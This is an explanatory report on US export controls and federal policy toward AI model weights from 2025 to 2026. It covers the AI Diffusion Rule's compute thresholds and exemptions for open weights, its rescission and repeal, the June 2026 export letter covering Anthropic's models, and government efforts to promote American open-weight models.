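# US federal policy on AI model weights, from the 2025 export control to the promotion of open-weight models

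## What did the January 2025 rule control, and why did it exempt open weights?

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first US export control on AI model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its outputs. The control was part of the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The control covered only the most powerful models whose developers keep the weights private, and exempted models whose weights anyone can download.

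Companies never had to comply with the rule, which set a deadline of 15 May 2025. That month BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, and its under secretary told officials not to enforce it, according to the law firm Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. In July 2025 the White House made encouraging open-weight AI a federal goal, and in June 2026 BIS briefly put closed models back under export control with a letter to the developer Anthropic. The 2025 rule is still the place to start because in it BIS defined which weights were too dangerous to send abroad freely and argued for exempting open ones.

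### Weights, open models and export licences

An AI model is a program that runs input data through a long series of mathematical operations. Developers first write the architecture, the code that arranges those operations, but at this stage the outputs are meaningless. Training then feeds the program large amounts of data and adjusts its weights until the outputs improve. BIS considered the weights the part worth guarding because architectures are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, while producing a new set of weights for a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips running for months. But the finished weights are just a file, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model, train it further, and more easily remove the safeguards that make it refuse to help with, for example, a chemical weapon.

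The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private and sells access to the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other people's software send requests to the model and receive answers. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download, run and modify the weights, even if the training data and code stay private. A closed-weight developer can cut off a customer who misuses the model, but an open-weight developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

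BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern civilian goods, software and technology with military uses. The EAR centre on a list of controlled items, each with an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). If an item fits an entry, the exporter needs a licence for the destinations that the entry covers, unless a standing licence exception applies. BIS also decides in advance how it will treat applications. Under a "presumption of denial", for example, an applicant should expect a refusal. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export, called a "deemed export", which matters a good deal to AI companies that recruit worldwide.

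The government had studied open weights before it wrote the rule. In his October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden asked for a report on "dual-use" models, those with both civilian and dangerous uses, whose weights are widely available. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency, delivered it in July 2024. NTIA considered marginal risk, meaning how much danger and how much benefit open weights add to what closed models and other technologies already bring. By that standard, an open model's ability to recite a hazardous recipe matters little if the recipe is in any library. NTIA advised the government to monitor open models and keep the option of restricting them later. BIS adopted that position in January 2025.

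### What the new entry covered

The rule added one entry for weights to the control list, ECCN 4E091. It applied to the weights of any model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations (individual calculations), including those used in fine-tuning and other later training. BIS spelled out the arithmetic for a very simple network. If the network has N weights, each item of training data takes 2N calculations to pass forward through the network and 4N to pass back, when the program works out its corrections. Training on D items therefore takes 6ND calculations. By the same formula, a model with a trillion weights reaches 10²⁶ after about 17 trillion items of data (in a language model, words or pieces of words).

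BIS used the number of calculations used to train a model as a "reasonable proxy" for its performance, citing evidence that more computation generally yields a better model of a given design, and it promised to consider better measures as they appeared. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ because copies of smaller models were already on computers around the world and foreign developers offered comparable ones, so controlling them would achieve nothing. BIS was aiming at models it expected soon, and government experts expected the generation at 10²⁶ to make threatening activities significantly easier. According to another law firm's summary, WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI*, BIS did not believe that any existing model yet met the test. In the rule's own commentary, BIS made the narrower statement that no open-weight model was known to have passed 10²⁶.

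The rule also covered distillation, a common technique in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. Counting only the small model's own training operations would miss most of the computation behind it. So if more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent on generating that data. If the source model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations spent on training it as well. For example, if a small model was trained with 10²⁵ operations, mostly on private outputs from a closed model trained with 2×10²⁶, it would count as at least 2.1×10²⁶ operations and fall under the entry.

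Any export of controlled weights needed a licence, whatever the destination. How hard it was to get one depended on where the recipient had its headquarters. BIS listed the United States and 18 partners:

- in Europe, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom
- elsewhere, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan

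Applications for recipients headquartered outside the listed countries faced a presumption of denial. BIS's commentary said at one point that the presumption would apply to every application, but the regulation limited it to these recipients. BIS justified the strict policy by arguing that a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent use of everything the model can do, and that further copies would be nearly impossible to stop.

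Companies from the listed places could avoid the licence application by using License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA). It let them receive controlled weights at sites anywhere except Macau and countries under US arms embargoes, including China. A US developer, for example, could have kept its weights in its own data centre in Brazil. Each site had to meet a demanding federal security standard for computer systems, undergo a yearly outside audit and vet its staff. The weights had to be stored on machines that held no other organisation's data. Operators also had to limit how fast data could leave. If an interface was still fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, they could offer only a narrow, well-defined API.

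BIS did not require a licence for deemed exports to permanent regular employees of companies headquartered in the listed places, including the United States. A Chinese engineer on the permanent staff of a Californian developer could therefore keep working with the weights.

The control also applied to models that had never been in the United States. The US already claimed jurisdiction over some foreign goods because they were made with US technology, and BIS extended that principle to weights. If a developer abroad trained a model above the threshold on advanced chips or servers subject to US export rules, those rules also covered the weights. BIS reasoned that nobody could train at that scale without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers used chips made with US technology. A French company that trained a large closed model on such chips would have needed US permission to send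 the weights to an Indian customer, even if it had finished the training on other hardware, and could have expected a refusal.

BIS placed no new restriction on using a model remotely, so the same Indian customer could have paid for access through an API. The rule governed where the file of weights was located, and BIS considered continued foreign access to the best models one of the rule's advantages. A separate and larger part of the rule required a licence for advanced AI chips worldwide and capped the computing power that most countries could import up to 2027.

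### The three exclusions

The entry did not cover published weights, however much computation went into training them. BIS relied on the EAR's general treatment of published information. WilmerHale cautioned that this treatment would cover "many" open models, depending on their licence terms.

The entry also did not apply to a closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model on a range of widely used benchmarks. This threshold assumed the most efficient published training methods, so it could differ from the number of operations the published model's developer actually used. It was not to fall when methods improved, so that companies could rely on it. An exporter could classify its own model by relying on guidance from BIS, or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy if they had issued any. Otherwise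 it could ask BIS for a ruling.

The remaining exclusion covered closed models built on published ones. Users of open models often need to fine-tune them, and BIS did not want a modest amount of private training to turn an uncontrolled model into a controlled one. The entry in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, limited the extra training to 2.5×10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of the matching amount of computation, whichever was higher. BIS's commentary in the same document puts the fixed amount at 2×10²⁵, and WilmerHale gave the limits as 10²⁵ operations or 10 percent. WilmerHale's figures may come from an advance copy that BIS had put online, though that is a guess. In a notice accompanying that copy, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) warned that the Federal Register version would prevail over it.

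### A worked example

Suppose a company has a closed model trained with 3×10²⁶ operations, and the best published model was trained with 5×10²⁵. Assume that the published model's developer used the most efficient published methods, so matching it would also take 5×10²⁵ operations. The closed model is controlled because its training compute is above both that amount and the threshold of 10²⁶.

Now suppose someone, anywhere in the world, publishes the weights of a better model that took 4×10²⁶ operations to train, again using the best published methods. The compute needed to match the best open model rises to 4×10²⁶ operations. The closed model took less than that, so the company may now export its weights without a licence, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

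The assumption about methods can determine whether the closed model stays under control. If the new model's developer had used compute wastefully, and published methods could have produced an equally good model with 2×10²⁶ operations, the new model would count as 2×10²⁶ and the closed model would stay under control. Conversely, a developer with efficient unpublished methods might use only 5×10²⁵ operations to train a model that everyone else would need 4×10²⁶ to equal. Publishing those weights would also release the closed model from control.

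Suppose a published model was trained with 2×10²⁶ operations, and that matching it would take the same amount of compute. The rule's limit on extra training would then be a quarter of that, 5×10²⁵, because this is higher than the fixed amount of 2.5×10²⁵. If a company privately adds 1.5×10²⁵ operations, its closed model has 2.15×10²⁶ behind it. That is more than the compute needed to match the published model, so the closed model would be controlled without the exclusion for derived models. The exclusion also covers a model with 3×10²⁵ operations of extra training, but one with 6×10²⁵ is over the limit and would need a licence. The 10 percent figure would have put the limit at 2×10²⁵ and made the model with 3×10²⁵ controlled too, which is reason enough to work from the published text.

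### Why BIS left open models alone

BIS gave two main reasons, and both depended on the state of the technology in January 2025.

BIS and the other agencies it consulted judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones, partly because open developers had used less computing power and partly because closed developers had private techniques that got more out of the same amount. Even without the exemption, a control at 10²⁶ training operations would not have covered any known open model.

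BIS also judged that the benefits of open release outweighed the risks "for now". Small independent groups could study the safety of open models and build defences, for instance against cyberattacks, and governments and outside researchers could examine the models for danger. Small companies could make products that require expertise the big developers lack. BIS said, for example, that many of the leading translation applications came from small organisations using open models. Only the developer, those who make a deal with it, and anyone who steals the weights can exploit a closed model's abilities.

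BIS presented the exemption as provisional. It said it was "not today" imposing controls on open weights and, citing NTIA's report, that the government would keep monitoring the risks and consider how to respond if they grew. It did not name a level of capability at which it would act.

### Does the exemption defeat the control?

An obvious objection to the exemption is that the company with a controlled model of 3×10²⁶ operations would need a licence, which BIS would presumably refuse, to send the weights to a single Brazilian bank, but could post them on a public website without one. The bank could then download them, and so could every military laboratory in China. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, shows that the security guidelines for data centres end with a clause headed "Exemption for Intentional Publication", under which none of their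 provisions prevents a developer from releasing weights on purpose. Publishing the weights would also raise the amount of computation needed to match the best open model, and could free competitors' closed models from control. This applies wherever the publisher is based, so a Chinese company could loosen the American control by publishing a good enough model.

BIS had in effect already conceded this by tying the control to the best published model. It argued that once a strong model is available to everyone, an adversary has "no incentive" to go after the weights of a weaker closed one. The control was meant only to protect the lead that closed models had over open ones, and requiring a licence for weights inferior to those already on the internet would lose American companies business and protect nobody. This seems right as an answer to the charge of incoherence. A rule can sensibly address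 theft and diversion while leaving publication to the developer, who has strong commercial reasons not to give away an expensive model.

The exemption relied heavily on those reasons, though. If a leading developer decided to publish anyway, the rule could not stop it, and BIS would have had to write a new one after the weights were out. The rule would also cover fewer models as open models caught up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a tracker run by a research group that measures AI progress, describes them in 2026 as getting closer to the most capable proprietary systems.

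A more technical weakness is that the rule compared models by training operations, while the argument was about capability. BIS itself observed that closed developers get more out of each operation. A closed model trained with 3×10²⁶ operations may therefore be better than a published one trained with 4×10²⁶, yet it would still be exempt. The argument about incentives fails for such a model, because its weights would still be well worth stealing.

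## Was the rule really withdrawn, and can the government still control model weights?

The AI Diffusion Rule is no longer law. BIS announced its rescission in May 2025 but left the text in the Code of Federal Regulations until 19 November 2026. In June 2026, while the rule was still in the Code but unenforced, the Commerce Department used a letter to put two closed models under export control for 18 days. The repeal removed the general licence requirement for weights, but BIS can still impose another.

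### The quarrel in May 2025 was about chips

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced it was rescinding the rule. It argued that the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls*. BIS also said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", the research firm Kharon reported. These countries were outside the list of 18 partners, and most of them faced caps on the computing power they could import. BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime, and promised a replacement "in the future".

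Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had opposed the rule from the start, arguing that it would manipulate the market and undermine American technology leadership. Nvidia welcomed the change as a chance to create jobs, build infrastructure with American equipment and reduce the trade deficit. Lisa Su, head of the rival chip company AMD, told a Senate committee that she wanted simple rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI, a developer of closed models, told the same committee that the aim should be "winning diffusion instead of stopping diffusion", with some guardrails.

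The strongest argument for the rule was that controls aimed only at China are easy to evade. A Chinese company that can't buy advanced chips directly may get them through a third country, or rent computing power from a data centre there. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* quotes BIS's aim of a "trusted technology ecosystem", which would keep adversaries out. Officials also said the restrictions were necessary to keep American companies ahead of Chinese competitors, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Officials Defend New AI Chip Controls, Say Trump Could Make Changes*. The Trump administration later accepted much of the argument about evasion. In November 2026 BIS restricted the supply of chips to data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, and required licences for chips going to five more countries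 where it saw a high risk of diversion.

The government gave up its only control on model weights during a dispute about chips, and neither side said much about weights. The three guidance documents that BIS issued with its announcement all dealt with chips, and Nextgov noted that the new measures did not cover closed model weights. Developers may have had less to complain about in the weights rule, because in January BIS had not believed that any existing model met its test, while the chip rules threatened sales that companies were already making.

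### A rule in force that nobody enforced

An agency normally has to issue a new regulation to rescind an existing one, but BIS had issued only a press release. BIS described the rescission as "announced" in one version of the release and "initiated" in the other. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the press release was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The act requires agencies to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before it can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to overturn the rule by a special procedure.

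In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (decision B-337935, 12 May 2026), GAO found that the planned rescission was not yet a final action, so Congress had nothing to review. But the order not to enforce the rule was final, and GAO held that it counted as a new rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress before the order could take effect.

Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO had accepted similar arguments before. In 2024, for instance, it found that the Education Department could spare student borrowers some of the penalties for missing payments over a one-year period without going through Congress, because the payments were still due and interest kept accruing. Commerce, by contrast, was acting as though exporters' obligations had disappeared. It had also told GAO that its decision would have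 a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which is hard to reconcile with a purely internal instruction.

Commerce conceded in its reply to GAO that it had begun the rescission but had not taken the steps needed to finish it. The rule would stay in the Code until it did.

BIS still did not enforce the rule, but the decision worried companies' lawyers. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking shipments of advanced chips and closed model weights against the rule, because it was still legally in effect and the government has five years to bring a case over an export violation. If a developer relied on the press release and sent controlled weights to an unapproved data centre abroad in June 2025, the government could bring a case until June 2030, by which time a new administration might choose to enforce the rule.

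Pillsbury also pointed to General Prohibition 10 of the export regulations, which forbids anyone to store, sell, move or service an item knowing that someone has exported it illegally. A cloud company that hosted the developer's weights could therefore also face liability. The government seems unlikely to bring a case over exports that BIS had publicly excused, and Pillsbury thought companies could arguably plead that they had relied on the announcement. But a press release offers little protection for a decision that may be scrutinized years later.

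BIS's decision to stop enforcing the 2025 rule also confused chip exporters. The rule had moved a 2023 licence requirement to a different section of the regulations, so exporters asked whether that requirement still applied. BIS had to explain that it did, and that advanced chips for companies headquartered in China still needed a licence, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reported.

### The repeal of November 2026

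BIS sent a final replacement rule to the White House budget office on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The old rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in August. At that point BIS planned to rescind it by the end of September, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), but it missed that date.

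The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally repealed the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about chips. In it, BIS stated that it had never enforced the Diffusion Rule. It also removed ECCN 4E091 from the control list, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) confirms. An investment newsletter, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), lists other deletions, including the provision on weights trained abroad with US-controlled chips, the guidance on spotting suspicious training of controlled models, and the definition of "model weights".

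The repeal took effect immediately, although BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Repealing a rule does not usually excuse earlier violations, so some of the legal exposure that Pillsbury described may remain, though the risk is lower now that the government has stated on record that it never enforced the rule.

### The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models

By then the administration had already shown that it was willing to control closed models by other means. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which BIS uses to tell a company that it needs a licence for specified exports. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce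 Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another American company had reportedly told senior officials about a weakness in the models' safeguards. Only ten days before the letter, an executive order had set up a voluntary scheme for developers to work with the government on releasing advanced models.

Anthropic could not check every user's nationality at short notice. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, late that Friday.

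On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the partners were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption did not cover Fable 5. Commerce ended the controls on both models on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*. The American Bazaar's *Trump administration reverses restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) reports that stronger safeguards had met the government's security concerns by then.

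### How the letter differed from the 2025 entry

ECCN 4E091 would have applied to every developer with a powerful enough closed model, while the June letter bound one company and named two models. For that company, though, the letter was far stricter. The 2025 entry had allowed foreign customers to use a model remotely, and foreign engineers on an American developer's permanent staff to work with its weights, without a licence. The letter required a licence for both. It also made no exception for allies, so British and Chinese banks alike needed one.

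The measures differ partly because they addressed different dangers. BIS wrote the 2025 entry, ECCN 4E091, to stop weights from being stolen or diverted. It would not have stopped people from misusing a model with weak safeguards, which they can do without obtaining the weights.

The 2025 rule also gave developers a test they could apply to themselves, starting from the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, and about four months to prepare. Commerce set out no technical threshold in the letter and relied on two general powers:

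- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows Commerce to set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- The export regulations allow BIS to tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

Mayer Brown thought that reports of the models' abilities gave BIS some factual basis for the second claim. But the firm said that using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person was unprecedented. It also noted that the law defines "technology" as information necessary for developing, producing or using another item, and that Commerce had not identified any item for which the models were necessary.

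Officials can send a letter faster than they can issue a regulation, which matters if they think anyone with an account can exploit a dangerous weakness. But other developers can't tell from the letter whether their next model will be treated the same way.

### Is using a model from abroad an export?

The letter's treatment of access was its most novel part. When someone in Toronto uses a closed model through an API, the weights stay on the developer's servers. BIS had long regarded comparable services as outside its rules. It advised in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export regulations, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also held that a company does not export software by letting foreigners use it on an American server, provided they cannot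 download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology.

Mayer Brown cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that companies widely relied on. The opinions were still on the BIS website when Commerce sent its letter, but in the letter Commerce nevertheless treated API access as a "release" of controlled technology.

A bill then before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would authorise BIS to regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown took the bill as a sign that BIS did not already have this power. The bill is weak evidence at best, since legislators also write bills to settle doubts about existing law. BIS's own opinions are better evidence, and although the agency could change its position, it had not withdrawn them.

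The scope of the new position is also unclear. If remote access is an export, American companies that sell AI services over the internet might need licences for many of their foreign customers. Mayer Brown also offered a narrower reading, in which BIS was worried about what these two models could produce and was not claiming authority over AI models in general.

*Legion LegalTech v. United States* ended before the court could test the government's theory. Legion, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its legal software on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued the government in federal court in Washington to have the order struck down, as The Next Web (2026) reported. It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later,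 and Legion dropped the suit after access returned, as its lawyers confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

The November 2026 rule does not settle the question either, despite having "remote access" in its title, because it concerns access to chips. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data centre also needs a licence if it starts providing such power later. BIS tied the requirement to the supply of the chips and to changes in their use, so it could restrict rented computing without declaring the rental an export. In Wiley's view, BIS has considerably narrowed its old position but not entirely overturned it.

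### What BIS could still do about weights

Weights are an easier case than access, because a developer that sends a copy of its weights to a foreign server has plainly sent a file out of the country. BIS claimed authority over such transfers in January 2025, and no court had ruled against the entry when BIS repealed it. BIS could write a new entry, or send a developer a letter about its weights alone. Mayer Brown suggested using ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category for items that BIS wants to control before it settles on a permanent entry. BIS could then publish technical criteria that applied to every developer.

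The Constitution may also limit the government's control over model weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, and argues that any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections in case they do. A constitutional objection would probably be strongest if the government tried to stop a developer from publishing weights.

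A developer loses control of model weights once they are public (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). In June, the day after Anthropic's shutdown, the Chinese developer Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and advertised that any company could download it and run it on its own hardware anywhere. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, see the announcement as a response to the American order. The model must have been nearly ready by then, so the order explains the advertising better than the release. But the sales pitch was sound, because a government letter to a developer cannot switch off a model that customers have already downloaded.

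## What has the government done to promote open-weight models?

The federal government has promoted open-weight models mainly by endorsing them and, according to press reports, by leaving them out of its new scheme for testing advanced models. It has also supported research computing and helped fund one open developer, but it has no general programme that pays companies to publish weights. Officials have become alarmed at how many American businesses use Chinese open-weight models. By December 2026 they had restricted the chips that Chinese developers train on, but had not imposed a general ban on the models.

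### The AI Action Plan

The policy of promoting open-weight models comes from the *2025 AI Action Plan*, which the White House published on 23 July 2025. One section covers open-source and open-weight AI. The White House treated the two alike, although developers of open-source models usually publish code, and sometimes training data, along with the weights.

Some of its reasons resemble those BIS had given in January. Start-ups can adapt an open model without depending on a closed developer. A hospital or government office that can't send sensitive data to an outside company can run the model on its own machines. Academic researchers often need a model's weights and training data to do rigorous experiments.

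The White House also argued that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in some areas of business and research. It wanted leading open models to be "founded on American values". BIS had seen open weights as a risk worth tolerating for the time being, but the White House now worried that America didn't have good enough open models.

It still left the decision to publish "fundamentally up to the developer", and said the government should provide a supportive environment. It made five recommendations:

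- Officials should work with industry on a financial market for computing power. At present a company that needs a lot of it often has to sign a long contract with a giant cloud provider, which most academics and many start-ups can't afford. In a market like those for commodities, a small lab could buy a week of computing today, or fix a price now for computing it will need next year.
- Technology companies should give researchers more computing, models, data and software through the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a programme led by the National Science Foundation (NSF).
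- The government should build a "lean and sustainable" organisation to run NAIRR for more researchers and teachers.
- The White House science office should publish a new national plan for AI research, to guide federal spending.
- NTIA, the agency that had studied open weights in 2024, should bring interested parties together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.

These recommendations have no legal force on their own, and a policy document can't appropriate money. The NAIRR recommendations depend on NSF's budget and on what companies are willing to contribute. Officials could use the research plan to direct money that Congress has already provided. They would have to rely largely on persuasion for the computing market and the NTIA meetings.

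Only the NTIA recommendation mentions open models. The others would help anyone short of computing power or research funds, including a start-up that wants to train a closed model. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, argued in its commentary on the plan that the country also needs to invest in organisations that release strong open models and have no conflicting commercial interests.

In other sections on security, the plan recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, work with developers to examine the most advanced models for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. This recommendation does not distinguish between open and closed models. The plan also recommends that CAISI look for backdoors and other malicious behaviour in adversaries' models, assess how widely Americans use foreign AI, and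 test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

### What followed the recommendations

The clearest example of federal funding for an open developer is a grant to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle non-profit that publishes training data and code as well as weights. In August 2025 NSF and the chip company Nvidia committed $152 million, about half each, for Ai2 to build open models for scientific research. The announcement came three weeks after the Action Plan, but a grant of that size takes much longer to arrange, so the plan probably didn't cause it. The sum is large for academic research but small compared with the billions that leading AI companies spend.

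NSF also invited proposals in 2025 for a centre to run NAIRR, as the plan had recommended. It is unclear how much progress officials have made on the computing market, the research plan or NTIA's meetings. The White House set no deadline, budget or target for any of the five recommendations, so agencies would have trouble showing that they had succeeded.

The government has acted on the recommendation to examine Chinese models. CAISI tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) cites the results as evidence that Chinese models are much easier than American ones to "jailbreak", meaning to get around their safeguards with prompts. The institute, a conservative think tank, calls this testing independent. CAISI is independent of the developers, but it is part of a government that wants American models to outcompete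 Chinese ones.

### The search for an American alternative

On 15 September 2026, more than a year after the plan, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that developing more American open models was key to competing with China, according to Revell (2026), in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*.

In November, two committee chairmen from the president's party published a more critical assessment. The joint report by Andrew Garbarino (2026) of the House Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the House Select Committee on China examined American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They found that the United States "lacks a competitive open-weight alternative" at the price and performance customers want. The committees had set out to assess the American open-weight strategy as well as the Chinese models, according to the House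 Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

That month two senior House Republicans urged Trump to back low-cost American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

The chairmen attribute the low price of Chinese models to subsidies. They say leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses, with support from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and cheap computing. The Manhattan Institute attributes the low price to competition. Once a developer publishes weights, any company with servers can run the model and sell access to it. Hosts such as Amazon, Microsoft and the smaller firms Together AI and Fireworks then undercut one another until the price approaches the cost of computing.

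Both explanations may be right, because they concern different costs. Subsidies help Chinese developers pay for training, but an American host that downloads the finished model still has to pay for its own chips and electricity, and it sets its price accordingly. An American open model of similar size and efficiency should therefore be about as cheap to use, if somebody pays to train it. The Action Plan largely leaves developers to cover the cost of training.

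Leading AI companies want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate against security threats, including the theft of their models. The Manhattan Institute proposes giving that protection only to companies that release capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after those versions pass independent risk evaluations. The institute argues that American open releases are now voluntary one-offs, so software developers can't plan around the next one. A company could still keep all its weights private, but it would not get the legal protection.

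Congress has considered the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which would promote the use of American open models and publicise the risks of models from foreign adversaries. *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Congress "advanced" the bill on 1 September 2026. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) uses similar wording. Advancing a bill is only a step towards passing it, and it is unclear whether this one has gone any further.

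### Testing before release

The government's other measure to promote open models is an exemption from a voluntary scheme for examining powerful models before release. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026). Much of the order concerns defending government networks, hospitals, banks and utilities against cyberattacks, but it also gave officials 60 days to set up the scheme.

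Under the order, agencies must develop a classified set of tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

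Developers don't have to take part in the testing. The order says nothing in its section on testing authorises a mandatory licence or approval for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. But this assurance covers only that section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The Commerce Department used its export powers against Anthropic's models ten days after the order.

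The order does not mention open weights. Because the NSA's threshold depends on hacking ability, an open-weight model could in principle meet it. But three unnamed people familiar with the policy told POLITICO that the framework officials drew up that summer would not apply to open-source or open-weight models. They said it would focus on the top products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*).

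White House officials had reviewed the framework with technology companies on 4 August, the day before the article appeared. They had not published it, so the exemption is known only from press reports. The sources' account is plausible but does not show how the framework defines an open model or whether a company could avoid testing a closed model by promising to publish it later.

Suppose an American company has two new models with equally strong hacking capabilities, and plans to sell access to one and publish the weights of the other. The NSA could designate the closed model, and the government could then examine it for up to 30 days before any outside partner received it. Under the reported framework, the government would not ask the company to submit the open model. The company could still offer it to CAISI, since the Action Plan recommends security testing for advanced models of both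 kinds.

The exemption matters less for Chinese models, because a Chinese developer would be unlikely to volunteer its unreleased work to the NSA anyway.

### The order and accord of September 2026

On 29 September Trump signed another executive order, and six AI companies made a separate accord with the administration. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), the order's main purpose was to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that federal agencies must now use the new term in official documents and communications. The new term does not change how the government treats open weights.

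The accord has more to do with safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The vice president presented the arrangement as a sign that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) more bluntly describes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

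It is unclear whether the accord treats open models differently from closed ones. An audit or a board review could affect whether a company publishes weights, but the accord would not bind developers that had not signed it.

### What officials considered doing about Chinese models

The Chinese company Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026. American officials then considered putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, banning government purchases of their models, and making companies that host the models legally liable.

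The Entity List is BIS's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, software or technology. Being listed does not stop Americans from downloading what an organisation has published. Zhipu, which also calls itself Z.ai and released GLM-5.2 in June, was already on the list. Listing Moonshot would make it harder for the company to buy American products for its next model, but anyone who had downloaded Kimi K3 would still have it. A listing would also add less than it might seem, because BIS already required licences for advanced chips going to companies headquartered in China.

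A procurement ban applies to government agencies and, depending on how officials write it, to their contractors, but other businesses could keep using Chinese models. Making hosts liable would probably affect the largest number of private users, because few companies own enough hardware to run a very large model themselves. Companies with enough hardware could still do so, and officials would have to identify Chinese models after other developers had modified and renamed them.

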